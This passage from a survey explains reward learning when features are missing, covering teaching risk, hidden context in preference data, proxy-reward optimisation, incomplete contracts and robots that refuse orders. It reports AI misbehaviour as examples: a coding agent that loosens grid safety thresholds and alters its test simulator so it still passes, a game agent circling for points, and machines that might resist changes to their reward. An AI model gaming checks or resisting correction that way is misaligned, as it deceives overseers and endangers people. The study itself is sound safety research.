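In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) analyse how much a learner can lose by matching an expert on the wrong features. The true reward is w · φ(s), with w scaled to norm 1. The learner observes Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A represents the learner's view of the world. For a robot that measures length but not the laptop, A = (1 0), which keeps the first feature and drops the second. Other matrices can represent a sensor that measures a mixture of features.

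Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on matching the expert's average on every feature. This learner can only match Aμ, so its feature expectations may differ from the teacher's in any direction that A maps to zero. Those directions form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the most reward that one unit of movement within the kernel can add:

ρ(A; w) = max w · v, over all v in the kernel of A with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

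The risk ρ equals the length of the part of w in the kernel of A. It is 0 if the learner can observe everything the reward depends on, and 1 if it can observe none of it. When A drops some features, ρ is the norm of the missing weights divided by the norm of all the weights. For the mug, that is 4/√17, or about 0.97, if the robot knows only about length, and 1/√17, or about 0.24, if it knows only about the laptop.

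Write μ_T and μ_L for the feature expectations of the teacher and the learner. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own view, then

|w · μ_T − w · μ_L| ≤ ρ × ‖μ_T − μ_L‖

If it only comes within ε, the difference in performance is less than

ε / σ(A) + ρ × D

where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to its kernel. When A only drops features, σ(A) = 1. With nothing missing, the second term disappears and Abbeel and Ng's bound remains.

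With only two paths at the desk, the length-only robot loses nothing despite its high teaching risk. To match the owner's average length of 5.76, it must take the detour on 88% of trips, so it also crosses the laptop as often as the owner does. If a third path of length 6 also crosses the laptop, the robot can match the average length while crossing on every trip. It then loses 0.88 × 4 = 3.52 per trip, which is the maximum the first bound allows after conversion to the owner's units.

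Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell has its own feature. The machine starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The norm of the weights is √2.5, which gives the following teaching risks:

| Cells the learner observes | Missing weights | Teaching risk |
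|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | √2.5 / √2.5 = 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −1, 1 | √2 / √2.5 ≈ 0.89 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | −0.5, 0.5 | √0.5 / √2.5 ≈ 0.45 |
| All five | None | 0 |

Observing the middle cell and the two outer cells gives half the risk of observing the three central cells, because the largest weights are at the ends.

A learner that observes only the middle cell can do worse after seeing demonstrations of the optimal policy than after seeing demonstrations of a mediocre one. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, earning a long-run average reward of 0.75 per step. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, earning −0.75 per step. Both policies visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner that matches those visits may end up with either. A more cautious teacher could go to the middle and alternate between cells 3 and 4, earning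 0.25 per step. The only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration is its mirror image, which earns −0.25 per step.

The mediocre demonstration is better only in the worst case. If the learner were equally likely to adopt either matching policy, its expected reward would be 0 with both teachers. This learner cannot tell right from left, and the optimal policy takes the machine to where the two differ most.

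Haug and colleagues also prove that an optimal teacher can appear to make mistakes. If the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary and ρ is above 0, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. They bound how suboptimal it looks under the most favourable of these rewards by a quantity proportional to ρ / √(1 − ρ²). When A only drops features, this ratio equals the norm of the missing weights divided by the norm of the known ones, which is 4 for the length-only robot. The result can fail without the smoothness assumption. In the desk example, always taking the detour looks optimal to a robot with a positive weight on length.

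In experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random views of the features. The learners' performance varied less when the teaching risk was lower, but many did well despite a high risk, so the bound is often much too pessimistic. The risk also depends on the units of the features, because measuring length in centimetres instead of metres makes the weight on length a hundred times smaller. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, so a robot cannot calculate its own, but a teacher who knows the weights can use the risk to decide which feature to teach next.

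### Hidden context

A camera could detect the laptop, but other missing features describe the person giving feedback or the occasion on which they gave it. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the learned reward. It includes who gave the feedback, on what day, and which instructions they were following. In one of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

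The learned reward combines these conflicting preferences by a rule that its designers may never have considered. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. Suppose five people share the desk, and each has a weight of −1 on length. Three have a weight of 0 on the mug passing over the laptop, and the other two have a weight of −10. The robot asks all five to compare the direct path, the detour, and a long detour of 8 units that also avoids the laptop. Each person always picks the path that is better by their own weights, and the robot does not record who answered.

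| Path | Preferred to direct | Preferred to detour | Preferred to long detour | Average win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | −8 |
| Detour | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | −6 |
| Long detour | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −8 |

The learned reward ranks the detour first, although three of the five people prefer the direct path to both alternatives. If the robot never asks about the long detour, the direct path wins 60% of the comparisons and ranks first. The order of the other two paths therefore depends on whether the robot asks about the long detour, even though it is nobody's favourite.

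*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each option equals the actual one, much as predicted and observed feature totals match in maximum-entropy learning. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate, which is the Borda count ranking. The proof assumes that the learner has the true preference share for every pair and can give each option any reward. Real reward models are trained on only a few pairs and have to generalise from them, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

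The detour also has the highest average reward in this example, but comparisons alone cannot guarantee this. If the two people who mind the laptop had a weight of −4.5 on it, all five people would give the same answers as before, but the direct path would have the highest average reward, at −5.8 against −6 for the detour. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average reward from comparisons with hidden context. The learned ranking does agree with the average reward if the hidden context varies every option's reward independently and with the same distribution. The laptop violates this condition because it affects only the paths that cross it.

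Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness data gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model had no input showing which criterion a rater had used. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying which answers were helpful, so separating the data isn't a complete solution.

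Adding features of the answers may not help when the missing feature describes the raters. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. A model whose only feature is the same for the first and third answers must predict 50% for that pair. A second feature lets the model distinguish all three answers, but no reward can reproduce these circular preferences. The best fit gives all three equal rewards with or without the second feature, so adding it doesn't improve the fit. Three equal groups of raters with different rankings would produce these shares, and a model given each rater's group could fit all three rankings.

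### How much could be missing

Records of past decisions often omit information the decision-makers had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, conventional inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. An equally good explanation is that the doctors were right and the records are incomplete.

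The method assumes that the experts were nearly optimal and estimates how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. It first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded observations. It then holds this reward fixed and finds the smallest adjustments that would make the experts' actions look optimal. Each trajectory, such as one patient's stay in intensive care, has its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the recorded state. The total size of these adjustments, averaged over trajectories, measures the potential missingness. Economists use similar sensitivity analyses to estimate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a regression result.

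Benac and colleagues tested the measure on simulated navigation tasks in which they knew what was missing. The measure was 1.2 when one hidden variable determined a single turn, and 1.1 when one variable determined two turns. When two independent variables each determined one turn, it was 2.7. The measure therefore rose with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions that depended on it.

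They also applied the method to real intensive-care records of treatment for dangerously low blood pressure. The measure was 13.7 when the model included only the time, and adding variables that predict treatment poorly barely changed it, to 13.6. With all 14 clinical variables, it fell to 5.6. The remaining 5.6 may reflect bedside observations missing from the database, but it may also reflect mistakes or differences in practice between doctors, because the method attributes every departure from optimality to missing information. The adjustments raised agreement with the clinicians' actions from 63% to 89%. However, the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own treatment, so the improvement is not evidence that it could predict how clinicians would treat a new patient.

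### Wrong features or a wrong model of choice

The other explanation, that the doctors made mistakes, concerns how people choose rather than what they care about. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study errors in the model of choice separately. In their framework, a person with the true reward R* behaves according to a rule g, while the learner assumes a different rule f. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). They ask which pairs of f and g guarantee that R_H has the same optimal policies as R*.

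A learner that assumes noisy rationality still learns a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no departure from it. If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, even the noisily rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β. Neither model can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the state. These results do not distinguish small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, went on to work out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed rule before the error in the reward exceeds a given threshold.

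Their 2022 analysis extends to rewards that are linear in a set of features, provided that the true reward is one of them. A missing feature breaks this condition, and can do more harm than a wrong model of choice. Suppose the mug's owner takes the better path 70% of the time, however much better it is. A robot that has both features but assumes noisy rationality would learn weights of about −0.42 and −1.69 from the desk and the kitchen. Both are too small in magnitude, but their ratio is right, so the robot chooses well. The length-only robot at the desk has a correct model of choice but still learns to take the longer path in the kitchen.

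In practice, the two kinds of error are hard to separate. Steinhardt and Evans consider a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may falsely believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Only the last explanation would involve a missing feature, but a single observation is consistent with all three. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that treated her as noisily rational assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allowed for procrastination never did.

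The mug permits a similar confusion. At least three explanations predict detours on 88% of trips at the desk:

- The owner dislikes both long paths and crossing the laptop, with weights of −1 and −4 and β = 1.
- The owner likes long paths, with a weight of +1 on length and β = 1.
- The owner dislikes long paths but systematically chooses the worse option, with a weight of −1 on length and β = −1.

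Watching which path the owner chooses in the kitchen would test the missing-feature explanation, because only the explanation that includes the laptop predicts the shorter path there. No choice in any room could distinguish liking long paths from systematically choosing badly, because β times the weight is +1 in both cases.

A missing feature that varies independently of the known ones can also be indistinguishable from noise. When the laptop moved at random, the owner took the short path on 56% of trips. Someone who didn't care about the laptop and had a weight of −0.12 on length would take it just as often. If the laptop was always under the short path in one room and under the long path in another, a robot that recorded the room would find that the owner took the short path on 12% of trips in the first room and nearly all trips in the second. Random errors would not produce that difference.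 But if the robot records nothing related to the laptop's position, the two explanations predict exactly the same data, however many trips it observes.

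## What happens when an incomplete reward is optimised

A robot can have the right weight on every feature on its list and still do harm, because it will give up any amount of a missing feature for a small gain on a listed one. Suppose the robot that measures only path length has learned the owner's true weight of −1 by watching trips in the kitchen. At the desk, it always takes the direct path over the laptop and earns a true reward of −8 per trip, while the owner averages −6.24. If it had learned from trips at the desk instead, it would have the wrong weight of +1, but it would take the detour and earn −6. While the laptop is missing from the list, correcting the weight on length makes the robot behave worse at the desk.

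The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this kind of failure in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared it to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food.

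Optimising an incomplete reward pushes only some omitted variables to extreme values. The robot crosses the laptop because that shortens the path, but it gains nothing by changing the colour of the mug, which has no effect on the path. The system must also be able to push the variable a long way and keep optimising until it does. With only two paths to choose from, the robot can do at most 2 worse per trip than the best path.

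Optimising an incomplete reward can produce extreme values without a dramatic failure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points. The system found that it could score highly by circling around targets on the course, and it did not finish the race.

### A fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which it can be proved when an incomplete objective does harm. The world has L attributes that people always want more of, so true utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the cost function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

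The designer gives the robot a proxy reward, meaning the reward it actually receives as distinct from what the designer wants. The proxy rises with each of J listed attributes, where J is less than the total L, and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, because users' attention and screen space are limited. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

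Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. It raises the two listed attributes equally and pays for this by cutting the other two equally:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

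Optimisation raises true utility at first because the listed attributes start out scarce. After true utility peaks at 20, further optimisation lowers it, and the omitted attributes lose steadily more for each unit the proxy gains. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 while the omitted attributes lose a total of 2. A designer who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout and could not tell when true utility had peaked.

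Including more attributes in the proxy reduces the damage. True utility would end at 10 if the proxy contained only one of the four attributes, and at 17.3 if it contained three. Optimising three therefore leaves people better off than they were at the start, when true utility was 16, even though the fourth attribute falls to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states Russell's remark precisely for this model. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, which would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, because an attribute's lowest value may be tolerable.

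### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem concerns when optimisation must push true utility below any level u, however low. This happens for every incomplete proxy if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- For every u, the set of possible states with true utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u.
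- The omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the proxy.

In the proof, a state is acceptable if its true utility is at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy reward among them. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute further and use the resources to raise a listed one. The new state has a higher proxy reward than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps increasing the proxy reward eventually reaches such a state, whatever algorithm it uses.

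Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an example of this theorem, but the loss of true utility in it is limited. Its budget constrains a sum of squares, which rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero. Lowering diversity below zero would therefore use more of the budget and leave less for the attributes in the proxy. With this proxy, true utility can't end below 14.1, even if diversity and well-being could be negative.

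A simpler case shows how the loss can grow without limit. Suppose there are two attributes, each contributing 1 − e⁻ˢ to true utility when its level is s, and the levels can add up to at most 0. Both start at 0. If the proxy includes only one of them, the robot moves b units from the omitted attribute to the listed one, and true utility becomes

U = (1 − e⁻ᵇ) + (1 − eᵇ)

This is about −1.1 at b = 1, −18.1 at b = 3 and −146 at b = 5. The listed attribute can never contribute more than 1, while each further unit taken from the omitted attribute subtracts more than the one before.

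If each attribute instead contributes s to true utility, the same transfer gives b − b = 0 and the loss disappears. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such differences with an attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly the true utility gained by spending a little more of the resource on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the exponential case, the sensitivity is e⁻ˢ, which shrinks towards 0 as the attribute grows, while in the linear case it is always 1. They prove that the compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity never increases and tends to 0 as the attribute grows. They also require U and C to be sums of one term per attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute to cost at least some fixed amount. The two cases therefore differ in whether sensitivity diminishes, which can result from either falling benefits or rising costs.

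A linear reward with a linear budget never meets the compactness condition, but optimising it can still do harm. Suppose a unit of either attribute uses the same amount of the budget, and people value a unit of the omitted attribute at 4 and a unit of the listed one at 1. Moving b units from the omitted attribute to the listed one then lowers their utility by 3b, and this loss has no limit if the omitted attribute has no minimum. If the values were reversed, their utility would rise by 3b. The harm from a linear reward therefore depends on which attribute the designer left out, whereas under diminishing sensitivity any omission can be ruinous.

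### Trade-offs, modest targets and uncertainty

Real features do not always compete for resources. In the model, reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources that the robot can use, which rules out attributes that can only improve together. If the owner moves the laptop to the far end of the desk, the shortest path also avoids it, and the length-only robot does what the owner wants. In the recommender example, revenue and community well-being are assumed to compete, but whether they do on a real platform has to be measured.

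The recommender would do best if it stopped when the proxy reached 10. The designer could set 10 as a target instead of maximising the proxy, but choosing that number requires knowing something about the attributes the proxy leaves out.

A modest target may not remove the incentive for extreme behaviour either. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post that examines Russell's remark, considers a machine that should produce a set number of widgets. If its penalty is the square of the amount by which production misses the target, the average penalty is

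(average production − target)² + variance of production

Suppose the target is 100, and ordinary production averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The average squared-error penalty is 100, all of it from variance. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 would cut the penalty to 1, so the machine has a reason to build excess capacity or take control of its suppliers. It would still push a quantity to an extreme, but that quantity would be the variance rather than the number of widgets. How far it would go depends on the resources this takes and what else the objective contains.

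Another forum post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that extreme values are likely only when a system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty may deter a machine from drastic actions, but only from those that might lower the proxy. A robot unsure whether the laptop's lid is slippery may avoid it because slipping would delay it, but once it knows the lid is safe to cross, it has no reason to avoid the risk of a spill. Uncertainty also creates the variance that the widget machine tries to eliminate, so overall it could make drastic action more or less likely.

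### Limiting side effects

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to stop the robot from changing omitted attributes. Suppose the designer knows the true utility function and builds the proxy from it by fixing the omitted attributes at their starting values. As long as the robot leaves those attributes unchanged, the proxy equals true utility, so increasing the proxy increases true utility by the same amount.

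In the recommender example, this is safe but useless. Holding diversity and well-being at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units of budget. The best way to divide the remaining 2 is to keep revenue and engagement at 1 each, where they started. True utility stays at 16, since raising it to 20 would require lowering diversity and well-being.

The restriction is also hard to implement, because the robot must leave a large and probably unknown set of attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that early work on limiting impact instead tries to restrict changes to the overall state of the world. But a useful robot has to change something. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot moving boxes across a room finds a vase in its way. A rule to minimise impact would protect the vase even if the boxes held medical equipment for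 trauma patients and breaking the vase was the only way to deliver it in time.

### Updating the proxy

The other remedy is to let the designer revise the list of attributes while the robot works. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first revision. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately.

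Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only when doing so allows gains in the proxy. They also assume that utility is concave and the cost function is convex, so further increases in an attribute bring smaller benefits at higher cost. If the designer includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the proxy, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. The designer must revise the proxy's attributes before the world moves too far from that state, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can react.

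In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. When all four attributes are at 5 units, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and the designer should stop the system. True utility is then at its maximum of 20.

The process can also stall far from the maximum. Suppose the first three attributes are at 1 and well-being is at 9.85, for a true utility of 12.85. The first three are equally sensitive, so a proxy that can include only two attributes must leave out at least one of them. Even an efficient robot might then take resources from that omitted attribute instead of from well-being.

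Combining the remedies avoids this problem. The designer lists only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed while it optimises. Suppose it finishes each step before the next revision:

| Step | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.85 |
| Trade well-being for revenue | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
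| Trade revenue for engagement | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Trade well-being for diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this combined method converges to the best possible state if the robot can hold omitted attributes fixed and does not interfere with revisions. The designer must also be able to judge the sensitivity of every attribute, including those currently omitted. Their model limits how many attributes a proxy can contain, but not how many the designer knows about. This assumption fits a designer who understands community well-being but cannot measure it continuously. A designer who has never thought of the laptop could not rank its sensitivity, so the guarantee would not apply until someone noticed what was missing.

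### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem between people. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every possible circumstance, so that the worker would always benefit most by serving the employer's interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that such contracts are usually impossible because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Reward designers face similar limits. They overlook side effects, engineering is expensive, and they have some objectives that no known learning method can capture. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so the practical task is to design good incomplete rewards.

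Leaving an easily measured feature out of a reward can be better than including it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because rewarding scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its reward for cooperating with other drivers is less reliable.

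The analogy with pay has limits. A smaller bonus changes a teacher's behaviour because the teacher has other reasons to act, including the effort of teaching to the test. Halving every weight in a machine's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer has to weaken one feature relative to the others or limit the optimisation itself. The underlying difference, according to LaCroix (2026) in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, is that a human agent arrives with their own goals while a machine gets its goals from its designers, so the conflict can arise simply because nobody can specify an objective completely. He adds that even a perfect objective would not be enough if people could not check what the system was doing.

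Employers and workers also sign deliberately incomplete contracts and plan to renegotiate once they know more, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer revises the proxy. Renegotiation between people can be difficult because the worker has to agree to the new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect a comparable difficulty with very capable machines, which might withhold information or resist changes to protect their current reward. They describe this part of their analysis as more speculative.

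A person hired to move boxes would walk around a vase in the way even if the contract did not mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to implied terms: laws and social norms fill the gaps in the contract, and the worker can work out that breaking the vase would bring a penalty or at least criticism. They conjecture that a robust solution for machines will also need to draw on these norms. The machine would have to work out what people around it would expect, as the worker does, because norms vary too much between communities and situations to be programmed in as a fixed set.

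### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a warning like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but without assuming a resource budget. They study objectives that score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the proxy reward in advance, and a highly capable machine then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

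One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward increases when the grid has fewer outages and when the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A random program would be unlikely to do this much damage because it would lack the necessary knowledge.

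Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as expected true reward below a safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies on the floor is useless but does little harm. The lower baseline is the best expected true reward when a capable machine optimises an objective chosen with no such information.

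They then calculate a minimum for how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here V is the safety threshold, and v is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward there. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. p is the average probability that a capable machine could bring about the most easily attained outcome. If p is small, the designer needs a long list of safe alternatives because most of them will be unattainable.

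This minimum depends heavily on the assumptions. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is only about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The total would then be prohibitive, but only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

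The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Features are meant to avoid this situation, because with a complete list a few weights are enough to score every outcome. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to known groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but they still assume that nothing carries over between groups and leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Their result is therefore strongest where no short list of features captures what people want, and applies much less to a task where such a list exists but the designer has left something out.

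Limiting the machine's capabilities can make a dangerous objective useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that with even a little information about people's preferences, some proxy improves on the higher baseline if the machine optimises it weakly enough. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Developers can weaken optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a language model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist but does not provide a way to find them, and a tighter limit reduces what the machine can achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the machine might reduce this loss by continuing to learn people's preferences during use, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, but they have not proved that this would prevent catastrophe.

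## Noticing that the features do not explain the person

A robot whose only feature is path length can explain the mug owner's detours by giving length a weight of +1. Suppose the designer bars positive weights, on the grounds that nobody likes a long trip for its own sake. The best-fitting weight is then 0, which predicts a detour on 50% of trips, but the owner takes one on 88%. No permitted weight makes the owner's behaviour look sensible, so either the owner is choosing badly or the feature list lacks something the owner cares about.

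The pattern of the misfit helps somewhat to tell these explanations apart. Someone choosing at random would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of taking the detour on at least 22 of 25 trips, so carelessness is a poor explanation for a steady 88%. A consistent mistake, such as a false belief that the detour is shorter, would still explain it.

The ban on positive weights is unnecessary if the owner has more paths to choose from. With the long detour of 8 units, which also avoids the laptop, the true rewards of the three paths are −8, −6 and −8, and the owner takes the middle one on 79% of trips. A negative weight on length favours the shortest path and a positive weight favours the longest, so no weight can favour the middle one. The best fit predicts the middle path on only 33% of trips.

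### Orders that no weights can justify

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can refuse orders. At each step, a person orders one of several actions. The robot estimates the weights of a linear reward from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under its estimate, whether or not the person ordered it. If the person sometimes errs and the robot has the right features, some disobedience is useful. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the average of its beliefs about the weights earns at least as much expected reward as one that follows every order, and the two behave identically only if the person never errs.

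Such a robot can follow an order only if some weights make the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action always earns 0. The other two earn the same amount with opposite signs, so one of them beats the middle action unless all three tie. If the person orders the middle action, the robot treats the order as a mistake, however often the person repeats it. A third feature on which the middle action scores well could justify the order, but a robot without that feature cannot consider this possibility.

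Milli and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong feature list by simulating a noisily rational person whose reward had 10 features. Each step offered 10 new actions with randomly drawn feature values, and β was 0.5 (2 in their notation, which uses the reciprocal). A robot whose model left out some features was less obedient than it should have been, and could earn less reward than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list. It still earned more reward than the blindly obedient robot, and eventually gained as much from its autonomy as a robot with the correct list.

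Geometry explains much of this difference. With a single feature, only two of ten randomly drawn actions can be best, the ones with the highest and lowest values of that feature, so the robot can never justify an order for any of the other eight. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some weights, so the robot can justify any single order.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features. The test uses a robot that picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable, with a generous limit on the size of the weights. After a single order, those weights make the ordered action best whenever any weights can. So if the robot would disobey an order had it received no others, no weights on its features can justify that order. A wrong guess about β does not affect the result, because it only rescales the estimated weights.

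The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks each one separately, as if it were the first. If its features could justify nearly all of them, it starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot got more reward than one without the check when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

The test cannot detect every missing feature. A robot with nine of the ten features could justify each of the first ten orders it received separately, so it would pass. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features, which limits the harm from disobedience but also makes any feature that is still missing harder to detect.

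### How well the features explain each input

A robot can also estimate how well its features explain each input, instead of only checking whether any weights justify it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do this for pushes on a robot arm in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from her body, and the push also happens to lower it. If the robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from the person, an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the arm lower.

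Bobu and colleagues' robot works out whether the push was an efficient way to change the features it knows about. It compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. In a simplified version with two dimensions, suppose she pushes 4 units sideways and 3 down. Pushing 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If she had pushed 3 down and only 0.5 sideways, β̂ would be 4. A low β̂ suggests that she was trying to change something other than the arm's height.

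The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that the push was about a feature on its list, using earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. It then updates its weights by

new w = old w + α × p × (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

where α sets the speed of learning. When p = 1, this is the ordinary update, and when p = 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

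Twelve people tested the estimate on a seven-joint robot arm carrying a cup. Each deliberately corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The researchers calculated β̂ for different lists of features the robot might have had. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017), and close to 0 when it did not. Pushes meant to correct an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them.

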